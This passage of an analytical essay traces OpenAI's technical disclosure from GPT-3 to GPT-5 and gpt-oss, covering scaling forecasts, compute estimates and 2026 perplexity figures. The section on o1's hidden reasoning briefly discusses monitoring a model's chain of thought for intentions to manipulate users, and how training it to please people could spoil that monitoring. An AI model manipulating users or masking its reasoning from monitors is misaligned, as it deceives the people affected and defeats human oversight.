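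Brown and colleagues admit that the clean examples might happen to be easier, which would hide the model's benefit from having seen the others. An outsider couldn't rule that out without the training data. But readers learned about the bug and could see which scores to discount, and the paper prints the exact wording of the test questions, so anyone with API access could try them.

The paper also has a substantial section on harms but no results on safeguards. After prompts such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 gave a male word a higher probability than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. The researchers also asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. Only 12% of the judgments on the most convincing article were correct. OpenAI added a short model card on GPT-3's intended uses and limits to the paper's online repository.

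### Codex and InstructGPT

The next two papers, less famous than GPT-3's, show that OpenAI kept publishing its methods after it started selling access to its models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) describes Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned to write computer programs. The paper gives the sizes of the models, the amount of code they were trained on and the rules for filtering it, and it identifies the source as public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Chen and colleagues also published their test problems so that other researchers could compare their models with Codex.

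However, the paper mainly covers the research models. It mentions that a distinct production version of Codex ran GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant, but doesn't describe that version in the same detail. With GPT-3, readers could at least assume that the model in the paper was much the same as the one on sale.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions. The method has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the fine-tuned model writes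 many more answers, the reward model scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The InstructGPT paper gives the number of prompts at each step and the settings, and describes the contractors and their instructions in some detail. A competent group with its own language model could follow the method. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

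Both papers describe what OpenAI did to a GPT model after pre-training. Neither required OpenAI to disclose a new pre-training run on the scale of GPT-3, so they don't show whether it was still willing to do so.

### ChatGPT and the models behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), but no paper. OpenAI wrote that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. It had used the same methods as for InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently. For instance, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI also listed some of the chatbot's faults, including a tendency to write plausible but wrong answers.

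A reader who knew the InstructGPT paper could therefore form a decent idea of how ChatGPT was fine-tuned. But OpenAI published no paper on GPT-3.5, the underlying model, and gave no parameter count, list of data sources or training compute for it. The launch post contains sample conversations but no test scores. OpenAI had published a system card for its image generator, DALL-E 2, earlier that year, but it didn't write one for ChatGPT.

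OpenAI cleared up some of the confusion on a documentation page called *Model index for researchers*, which matches API models with papers. It pairs the largest model in the GPT-3 paper with the API model davinci, for example. OpenAI cautions there that some API models have no paper, and that even the matched ones may differ from the models in the papers. According to the page, the GPT-3.5 models were trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The base model was code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003.

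Many researchers had tested text-davinci-002 during 2022, but it had a different base model from the InstructGPT of the paper. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had scored highly, without the reinforcement learning that is the paper's main subject. Only text-davinci-003 had that step. Researchers could easily have mistaken text-davinci-002 for the paper's model, and any study that attributed its behaviour to reinforcement learning was wrong about the cause.

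### ChatGPT or GPT-4 as the turning point

People usually date the end of OpenAI's technical disclosure to GPT-4, in March 2023. The checklist points to an earlier date.

| Item | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Architecture and size | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Training data | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Training compute and hardware | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Capability results | 2 | 2 | 0 |
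| Risk tests and safeguards | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Technical disclosure, the sum of the first four rows, falls from 6 for GPT-2 to 4 for GPT-3 and 0 for ChatGPT. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, GPT-4 couldn't score lower. GPT-3 gets 1 for training data because Books1 and Books2 are labels that nobody outside OpenAI could trace. Anyone who thinks the labels are good enough would give it a 2, which would make the drop from GPT-3 to ChatGPT one point larger. GPT-2 loses a point for timing because most of its risk results came months after the launch.

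The zeros for ChatGPT are a little harsh, because the checklist leaves out the training method, the one thing the launch post covers. OpenAI also presented ChatGPT as a research preview and a close relative of InstructGPT, whose paper was less than a year old. A company might reasonably think that a modest variation on a published method didn't need its own paper. GPT-4 is the better date for when secrecy became a declared policy, since OpenAI published a long report on it and openly declined to include the items on the checklist. OpenAI had announced no such decision when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

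But the excuse covers only the fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 was a new base model, and developers were using versions of it through the API in the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-3.5, which most people first used through ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped telling the public how it built its leading language models. It may have decided this earlier. OpenAI published its last full account of such a model's pre-training in May 2020, and no document from the next two years shows when it decided not to write another.

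The earlier date weakens one version of the step story, in which Microsoft's investment of January 2023 led to the secrecy around GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days before that investment and had finished training its base model about a year before the deal. The investment could have influenced OpenAI's choices about ChatGPT only through the negotiations before it or through Microsoft's existing partnership with OpenAI.

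## Reading the GPT-4 technical report

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI published a 98-page document on GPT-4, made up of a technical report and a system card. OpenAI explains in one sentence near the start of the report why it discloses so little there about how it built the model.

### What OpenAI withheld

In that sentence, Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, cite "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models and give "no further details" about:

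- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the training compute
- the construction of the dataset
- the training method
- anything "similar".

The last item is broad. In its 2024 assessment of GPT-4, Stanford CRFM cited this sentence as the reason for a zero on at least 14 questions, including how long OpenAI took to build the model, what software frameworks it used and how much energy training consumed.

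In the report, OpenAI does disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer, pre-trained on publicly available and licensed data and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of the InstructGPT paper. In its launch post, OpenAI also says that most of the training data ends in September 2021 and that it designed the supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. There it describes GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new training system. A paper on GPT-3.5 would therefore have described much of the system that later produced GPT-4, which may be why OpenAI never published one.

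OpenAI's staff disclosed a few more facts in interviews. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, Kahn (2023) reports that researcher Jakub Pachocki attributed GPT-4's better accuracy partly to its larger size and more data. His colleague Ryan Lowe told Kahn that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for about six months, partly on feedback from ChatGPT users and on conversations GPT-4 had generated.

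OpenAI also made two exceptions to its own rule. It said in the launch post that a GPT-4 classifier judged the model's answers to risky requests during fine-tuning, and that these judgments served as an additional reward. In an appendix to the report, it named two sources of training data, the practice problems of the mathematics tests MATH and GSM-8K, because their use affects how to read GPT-4's score on GSM-8K. The two sets made up a tiny fraction of the training data, so naming them hardly justifies a point on the checklist, and GPT-4 scores 0 on all four technical disclosure items.

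*MIT Technology Review*'s article *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023) called GPT-4 the most secretive release in OpenAI's history. By the checklist, ChatGPT's release was more secretive, because OpenAI released it without any test results.

### The test results

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a long series of exams written for people, using the latest public papers or practice exams it had bought. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. OpenAI also published poor results, such as GPT-4's 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which was no better than GPT-3.5's score.

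According to the launch post, GPT-4's abilities seem to come mainly from pre-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't improve its exam scores. OpenAI had therefore described the reinforcement learning but withheld the details of pre-training, which mattered more for these results.

The report includes a check for test questions in the training data. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question. If any of these appeared in the training data, it flagged the question. It then scored GPT-4 again without the flagged questions, and for the exams it reported the lower of the two scores. The check flagged a quarter of HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI had published with Codex, but GPT-4's score fell only slightly without them, from 67.0% to 65.6%. OpenAI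 also found that parts of another test, BIG-bench, had accidentally been included in the training data, and left that test out of its results.

This method misses questions that are reworded in the training data, and OpenAI didn't apply it to the fine-tuning data. Nobody outside the company can run a better check without the data. Still, the report gives scores, test conditions and a contamination check, which is enough for a 2 on the checklist for capability results.

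Outsiders could check some of the results in the GPT-4 report, though William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes tools for people who train their own models, told VentureBeat that readers had no way to validate them. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could give it the public tests, and Stanford CRFM awarded a point for results that outsiders could reproduce. But most developers had to join a waiting list, and they couldn't repeat the image tests because OpenAI hadn't opened that feature to the public. At launch OpenAI promised to keep the original version available only until 14 June, after which a different score might reflect a different model.

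IEEE Spectrum reported that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since its launch in February. If using GPT-4 under another name counts, outsiders could use the model for several weeks before OpenAI published any of these documents, and GPT-4's score for timing drops from 2 to 0.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

The most substantial technical result in the report is a forecast of GPT-4's performance. A developer can't afford to train a model this large several times with different settings, so it has to choose the settings on small models and hope they still work at full size. This makes a reliable forecast very valuable.

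OpenAI forecast the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the figure for a whole text is the average. OpenAI measured it on the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It assumed that the final loss depends on training compute, C, as follows:

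L(C) = aCᵇ + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the "irreducible" loss that would remain however large the model became. OpenAI took this term from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020), which interprets it as an estimate of how unpredictable the data are in themselves. Even a perfect model can't always guess the next word, because several words may be reasonable.

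To find a, b and c, OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same method, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve to their final losses. It then used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI says it made this prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. This is impressive because c is difficult to estimate from small models, whose loss is still far above it, and errors in c matter most for the largest models.

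The graph of this result doesn't reveal how much compute GPT-4 took. Its horizontal axis shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1 and its predicted loss is simply a + c. If G is the real number of operations for GPT-4, and C is now also in operations, the curve is

L = a(C/G)ᵇ + c = (aG⁻ᵇ)Cᵇ + c

Changing G changes only the constant in front of Cᵇ, so the same graph would fit a GPT-4 of any size. A reader couldn't work out G from the graph, even by measuring every point.

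Even if outsiders knew G, they couldn't fully check the result. They can't measure another model's loss on OpenAI's private code, so they can't add that model to the graph. They also have to trust that OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as GPT-4 and made the prediction when it says it did.

OpenAI made a similar forecast for HumanEval, this time from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI found that, for a suitable set of problems,

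−average(log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches 0, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. The formula needs a pass rate above zero for every model, and small models may never solve a hard problem. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for just one group, the third easiest, with 23 problems, on which the forecast was very accurate. Achiam and colleagues write that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

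OpenAI doesn't claim to have predicted GPT-4's exam scores. In the launch post, it admits that some abilities remain hard to predict and gives the example of hindsight neglect, a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), gives one reason why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss. The loss on a question depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer. Whether the model gets the question right also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, the model gets the question right when three wrong options have 20% each, but gets it wrong when one of them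 has 50%.

### Testing the two reasons

Competition and safety explain some of the omissions better than others. The table gives a rough judgment of how each withheld item could help a rival company, and how it could help someone build a dangerous model.

| Withheld item | Use to a rival | Use to someone with harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training method | Could copy what worked and skip failed experiments | The same, if they could afford to train such a model |
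| Size and training compute | Could judge how large a training run to pay for | Little without the rest of the design |
| Hardware | Could compare OpenAI's cluster with its own | Very little |
| Data mix and filters | Could improve its own data | The same as for the training method |
| List of data sources | Could collect or license the same material | Very little |
| Energy use | Could roughly estimate the compute | Very little |

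Competition helps explain the omission in every row, though least convincingly for energy use. Safety is a reason mainly for withholding the architecture, the training method and the preparation of the data, but few people with harmful aims could have used even that information in 2023. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told IEEE Spectrum that very few research groups could build a model like GPT-4 even with a full description. "But the competitors can, so that's the problem," he said. He found OpenAI's silence understandable for this reason.

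Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked the reasons similarly. In an interview with Vincent for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but expected this to change as models became capable of doing great harm. He also told Kahn that OpenAI was withholding the details mainly because of competition.

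There is a stronger safety argument, which Sutskever doesn't make in either interview. If OpenAI helped its rivals catch up, all the companies might feel pressed to release new models sooner and test them less. On this view, keeping secrets from a competitor also serves safety. But the argument would justify withholding almost anything a competitor might want, and an outsider couldn't tell whether a company believed it or was only protecting its profits.

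Withholding the training compute also hinders safety work. In the launch post, OpenAI calls predicting future capabilities "an important part of safety" and hopes that it will become a common goal in the field. People outside the company could forecast better if they knew how much compute it took to get GPT-4's results. The figure loses commercial value as rivals build larger models, but OpenAI kept the sentence about withholding it when it revised the report in March 2024.

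In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at Nomic AI, doubted that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons for hiding its training data, because doing so also makes the company harder to sue. Artists were already suing Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* points out that Stability had trained its model on a public dataset, so people could look up whether their pictures were in it.

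A fear of lawsuits would explain why OpenAI withheld the list of sources. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material. His silence is weak evidence that OpenAI feared lawsuits, since few companies would let an executive answer that question without a lawyer. But OpenAI could easily have had both legal and commercial motives.

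OpenAI doesn't list Microsoft's January 2023 investment among its reasons for withholding details. If the six months of fine-tuning ended around the launch, OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 by about September 2022, well before the deal. But it could have decided what to publish much later, perhaps in the last weeks before the launch.

### The reception

Vincent also asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing its research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he replied, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI is unwise. He argued that very powerful AI is too dangerous to give away. That danger is a reason to keep the weights private, as OpenAI had already done with GPT-3 while publishing its size, its training compute and most of its data mix. It doesn't explain why OpenAI could no longer publish a parameter count, since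 nobody can run GPT-4 with that number alone.

Schmidt mainly objected that people need to know about a model's training data to decide where not to use it, because the data shape what the model does. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow. Other people had rebuilt GPT-2's training collection from OpenAI's description, and Nomic had just made a searchable map of the copy. Schmidt said it was easy to find awful material in it. Nobody could do the same for GPT-4. Users can discover some of a model's faults by testing it, but a list of its data sources would help them choose what to test.

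Falcon accepted that a company has every right to protect its product. He objected to OpenAI presenting the document as research, with the length and look of an academic paper, when other researchers couldn't reproduce the work. He thought OpenAI just wanted to avoid being copied, because open-source versions of its products were appearing faster each time. He also feared that younger companies would follow its example, and asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

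Other researchers made similar complaints. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told IEEE Spectrum that scientists can't build on work they know nothing about. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, told Vice that she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify. It also bothered her that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the hours human raters had worked or the emissions from training. Neither competition nor safety is a good reason to keep the raters' hours secret.

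Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding the details but that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role in examining the risks.

### The promise to third parties

OpenAI had offered something similar. Immediately after the sentence about withholding, Achiam and colleagues write that OpenAI plans to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of being more open.

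There seems to be no public record of who these advisers were, what OpenAI showed them or what they recommended. OpenAI did give outsiders other kinds of access. Sutskever told Vincent that certain academic and research institutions could use its systems, and the launch post invited researchers to apply for cheaper access to the API. In 2024 Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI a point for this programme, which promised a decision within four to six weeks. The programme lets researchers query the model but doesn't tell them how OpenAI built it. Stanford CRFM found no sign that anyone outside the company could inspect or search the training data.

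OpenAI may have kept its promise in private, under confidentiality agreements. It set no deadline, named no advisers and didn't commit to publishing their advice, so an outsider can't establish that it broke the promise. For the same reason, the promise shouldn't earn OpenAI any credit for disclosure.

### What outsiders estimated

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from the research group Epoch AI, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67 times GPT-3's. When a developer doesn't publish this number, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design and training data, where the rule of six operations per parameter per token applies, or from the hardware and the length of the training run:

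operations ≈ chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose, for example, that a company ran 20,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed. The formula gives

20,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

These are round numbers chosen to produce a result near Epoch's, and OpenAI has confirmed none of them for GPT-4. Errors in them multiply, so if the guesses for the number of chips, the achieved speed and the training time were each 45% too high, the result would be about three times too high.

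An estimate of compute doesn't determine the model's size either. By the rule of six, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would train a model with 350 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 700 billion parameters on 5 trillion. If GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token, its full parameter count could be much higher than either figure.

Epoch labels the entries in its database by how far off they may be in either direction. Applied to a figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵, the labels mean the following:

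| Epoch's label | Margin | Range of operations | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 22 to 200 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 7 to 670 |
| Speculative | 30 times | 7 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 2 to 2,000 |

GPT-4 took more compute than GPT-3 even at the low end of the widest range, which fits Pachocki's remark about GPT-4's size and data. But the narrowest range still includes values above and below 10²⁵ operations, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A reader can calculate GPT-3's compute from its paper to within about 10%.

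Some outside figures are harder to assess because they aren't published in full. The commentary site LifeArchitect, on its page *GPT 4*, makes its figure for total training time available only to institutional clients.

Other estimates now depend on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. In a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI infers the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, and notes that this compute is similar to GPT-4's. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3 relies partly on xAI's statement that an earlier Grok model took more compute than GPT-4. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) uses GPT-4 as a unit for measuring data centres. If GPT-4 took three times as much compute as Epoch estimates, the data centre in Lee's title could do about seven such runs a month.

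## Checking what OpenAI said about how its models were built after GPT-4

GPT-4 already scored 0 on every technical item of the checklist, so finding out whether OpenAI disclosed even less about later models requires comparing the wording of its statements. These statements appear in the launch posts and in the short passages on training data in the system cards.

| Model | Architecture and size | Training data | Training method | Compute and hardware |
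|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One network for text, images and sound; no size | Web pages, code and mathematics, images and sound; material from partners, including Shutterstock | Training on all types of material together | Nothing |
| o1 | Nothing | Public data, partners' data and data made in-house, with a few examples of each | Reinforcement learning to reason before answering | Graphs without amounts |
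| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest model so far; no figure | The same three categories, with less detail | More pre-training, then fine-tuning much as for GPT-4o | Microsoft's Azure; no amount |
| o3 | Nothing | Public data, partners' data, and data from users, trainers and researchers | More reinforcement learning of the same kind | Ten times an unknown amount |
| GPT-5 | Several models and a router; no sizes | The same sentence as for o3 | Reinforcement learning to reason | No amount |

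The table's most specific fact about a network is that GPT-4o takes in speech, produces a reply and speaks it using a single network, which is why it can respond to a speaker's tone. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature used three models in a row: one turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Many models of the time weren't built like GPT-4o, so the statement earns 1 point for architecture. It was also good advertising, and it gave rivals little help in building such a network.

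OpenAI's descriptions of its training data became vaguer. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI listed the main types of data, said its partners supplied material such as paywalled content and archives, and named one partner, the picture agency Shutterstock. The o1 card still mentioned scientific literature and paywalled content. For o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI used the same sentence, which listed three broad categories. In it, OpenAI disclosed that some of the data came from users but didn't mention paywalled material. All five models score 0 for data, because naming one partner, whose share of the data is unknown, counts for no more than naming two mathematics datasets did for GPT-4.

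OpenAI disclosed little about its main new method, the reinforcement learning behind o1. The InstructGPT paper had given the number of prompts and the training settings. For o1, OpenAI published two graphs showing that the model's score on a mathematics competition rises with training compute and with time spent thinking, but it put no amounts on the horizontal axes. Jakub Pachocki, by then chief scientist, explained a little more in an interview with *Nature*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, he said that OpenAI combines human feedback with more classic reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks with clearly right and wrong answers. Human feedback can handle messier problems but is harder to scale.

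Technical disclosure therefore stayed flat near zero after GPT-4, with a small loss of detail about data that the scores don't register.

### The hidden reasoning of o1

With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI also began withholding part of the model's output. Before it answers, o1 writes out long reasoning in which it tries different approaches and corrects its mistakes. OpenAI included a few complete examples in the launch post. ChatGPT users saw only a model-written summary, and API developers saw none of the reasoning, though they paid for the hidden tokens.

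In the same post, OpenAI explained why it hid the model's reasoning. It wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an intention to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to be polite or to follow the company's content rules. But without that training, the reasoning may contain things OpenAI wouldn't want to show its customers. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among its considerations.

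The competitive reason is that a rival could collect thousands of o1's worked solutions and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The rival would then get much of the benefit of OpenAI's reinforcement learning without discovering the method itself.

On the day o1 launched, Simon Willison, a programmer who builds software on language models and writes about them, objected on his blog that hiding the reasoning was a big step backwards, because he needs to see how the models handle a prompt. A developer who gets a wrong answer from o1 can't tell whether the model misread the question or made a mistake in the last line. The summary is of limited help because nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the original. Within days, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was warning users who tried to make the model reveal its reasoning.

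The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the reasoning to please people, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding the reasoning. A company could show the raw text with a warning. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI made its own summaries more detailed a few weeks later. The best defense of OpenAI is that customers would complain about strange or offensive reasoning, and the company would then be tempted to train it away, making the reasoning unreliable for monitoring. That is plausible, but hiding the reasoning also means that only OpenAI can monitor it, except where it gives outside testers special access.

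### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented GPT-5 as a unified system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". According to the system card, ChatGPT uses a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the model will need tools such as web search, and whether the user explicitly asks it to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on usage data, including when people switch models by hand, which answers they prefer, and whether the answers are correct. When a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over.

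In the card, OpenAI named the models separately and listed the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. This is a specific fact about the design, so GPT-5 gets 1 point for architecture, although it describes how OpenAI combined the models, not how it built them. OpenAI didn't disclose the models' sizes, how often the router picks the wrong model, or whether the fast and reasoning models came from the same pre-training run.

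The router makes published test scores harder to use. A high score for the reasoning model is little use to someone whose question goes to the fast one. The day after the launch, Altman said a fault in the switching had made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was, and he promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Researchers can avoid the router by choosing a model directly through the API, but then they aren't testing what most ChatGPT users get.

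### Two releases in one week

On 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with a model card that reads much more like the GPT-3 paper.

| | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download | Withheld |
| Layers | 36 | Withheld |
| Experts | 128 in each layer, of which each token uses 4 | Withheld |
| Parameters | 116.8 billion, of which each token uses 5.1 billion | Withheld |
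| Training | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | No amount |
| Training data | Trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge | Three broad categories |
| The model's reasoning | Visible in full | Summary |
| Technical disclosure, out of 8 | 5 | 1 |

An expert is a block of parameters that the model uses for some tokens and skips for others. An outsider can check the total almost completely. Each expert consists of three square grids of numbers, 2,880 on a side, so the experts together have

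36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880² ≈ 114.7 billion parameters

Most of the remaining two billion parameters are in the attention steps and the vocabulary. Each token uses 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, or about 3.6 billion expert parameters in total. The parts that every token passes through bring the figure to 5.1 billion.

The training hours give a rougher estimate. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual for training. If OpenAI achieved 20% to 40% of that speed, 2.1 million hours would amount to between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth to a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By the rule of six, this would be enough to train the model on 50 to 100 trillion tokens. That is a lot for a dataset that OpenAI describes only as "trillions" of tokens. The chips may have run less efficiently, or the hours may include a good deal of reinforcement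 learning, and a token count would have helped to settle the question.

The model scores 2 for weights, 2 for architecture, 0 for data and 1 for compute. Its total of 5 is higher than GPT-3's 4.

The purpose of each model explains the difference between the two releases better than OpenAI's legal form, board or investors, which were the same on both days. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main product. With gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to win over developers who would otherwise have used open models from other companies, and these developers need the weights. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't keep the architecture secret, because anyone can read the number of layers and experts from the files. Releasing the weights would therefore have revealed much of the card's extra detail anyway.

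The company's structure could still have influenced how much OpenAI disclosed on average, including whether it released any open models. One pair of releases can't rule that out, but it does show that managers had a lot of freedom to decide how much to disclose under the same structure.

The data row is the most informative. OpenAI could publish the gpt-oss weights without revealing its data sources, and it described those sources as vaguely as it did for GPT-5. Safety is an unlikely reason, because the model was weaker than GPT-5 and already free to copy, so a list of sources would have added little danger. The list might have helped a rival or someone suing OpenAI over copyright, but the gpt-oss card doesn't show which of these was the motive.

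OpenAI also left the reasoning of gpt-oss visible, but advised developers to filter the raw text before showing it to their users. In the same week, it let other companies manage the risk of unfiltered reasoning from gpt-oss but kept GPT-5's unfiltered reasoning to itself. Worked solutions from GPT-5 would have been much more valuable to a rival than those from gpt-oss.

### What outsiders had to infer

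Readers can't tell from the GPT-5 documents whether its training run was larger than its predecessor's. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that GPT-4.5 was a very large model that took a lot of compute to pre-train, while GPT-5 appeared to be built on a smaller model with much more reinforcement learning, which probably didn't add enough compute to close the gap.

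Prices also suggest that GPT-5 has fewer active parameters than GPT-4.5. At launch, OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5. A model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run, but a company can also cut its prices because its chips have improved or because it wants more customers, so a sixtyfold difference in price doesn't mean a sixtyfold difference in size.

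People outside OpenAI use other clues to guess which models share a pre-training run. GPT-5 splits text into tokens the same way as GPT-4o, which led some to suspect that it was GPT-4o with new fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, since a company can use one tokenizer for many models. The date at which a model's knowledge ends is slightly better evidence. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024 and GPT-5.2's in August 2025, which suggests a new pre-training run between them.

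### The perplexity figures of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of scores for its base models, the models as they are after pre-training. It had kept this kind of information private since GPT-3.5. The scores first appeared in OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki. The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) was already discussing them on 22 November in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, eight days before the Altman and Brockman post that people often connect them with. He called the publication "great and rare transparency".

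Log-perplexity is another name for the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, assuming the usual natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measured its models on a held-out part of its own computer code.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
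|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that solved open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The last two columns follow from the second. The average is a geometric mean, which a few very bad guesses pull down sharply.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, one of the groups that had tested o3. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The earlier decline was uneven, however. The line for that period falls by less than 0.08 over about three and a half years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so most of the following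 years must have brought very little lasting improvement.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph the same way. The graph shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pre-training, above all from teaching models to reason. This fits Epoch AI's picture of GPT-5 as a smaller model with more reinforcement learning, but it doesn't confirm the compute estimate, because better data or a better method can lower the loss without more compute.

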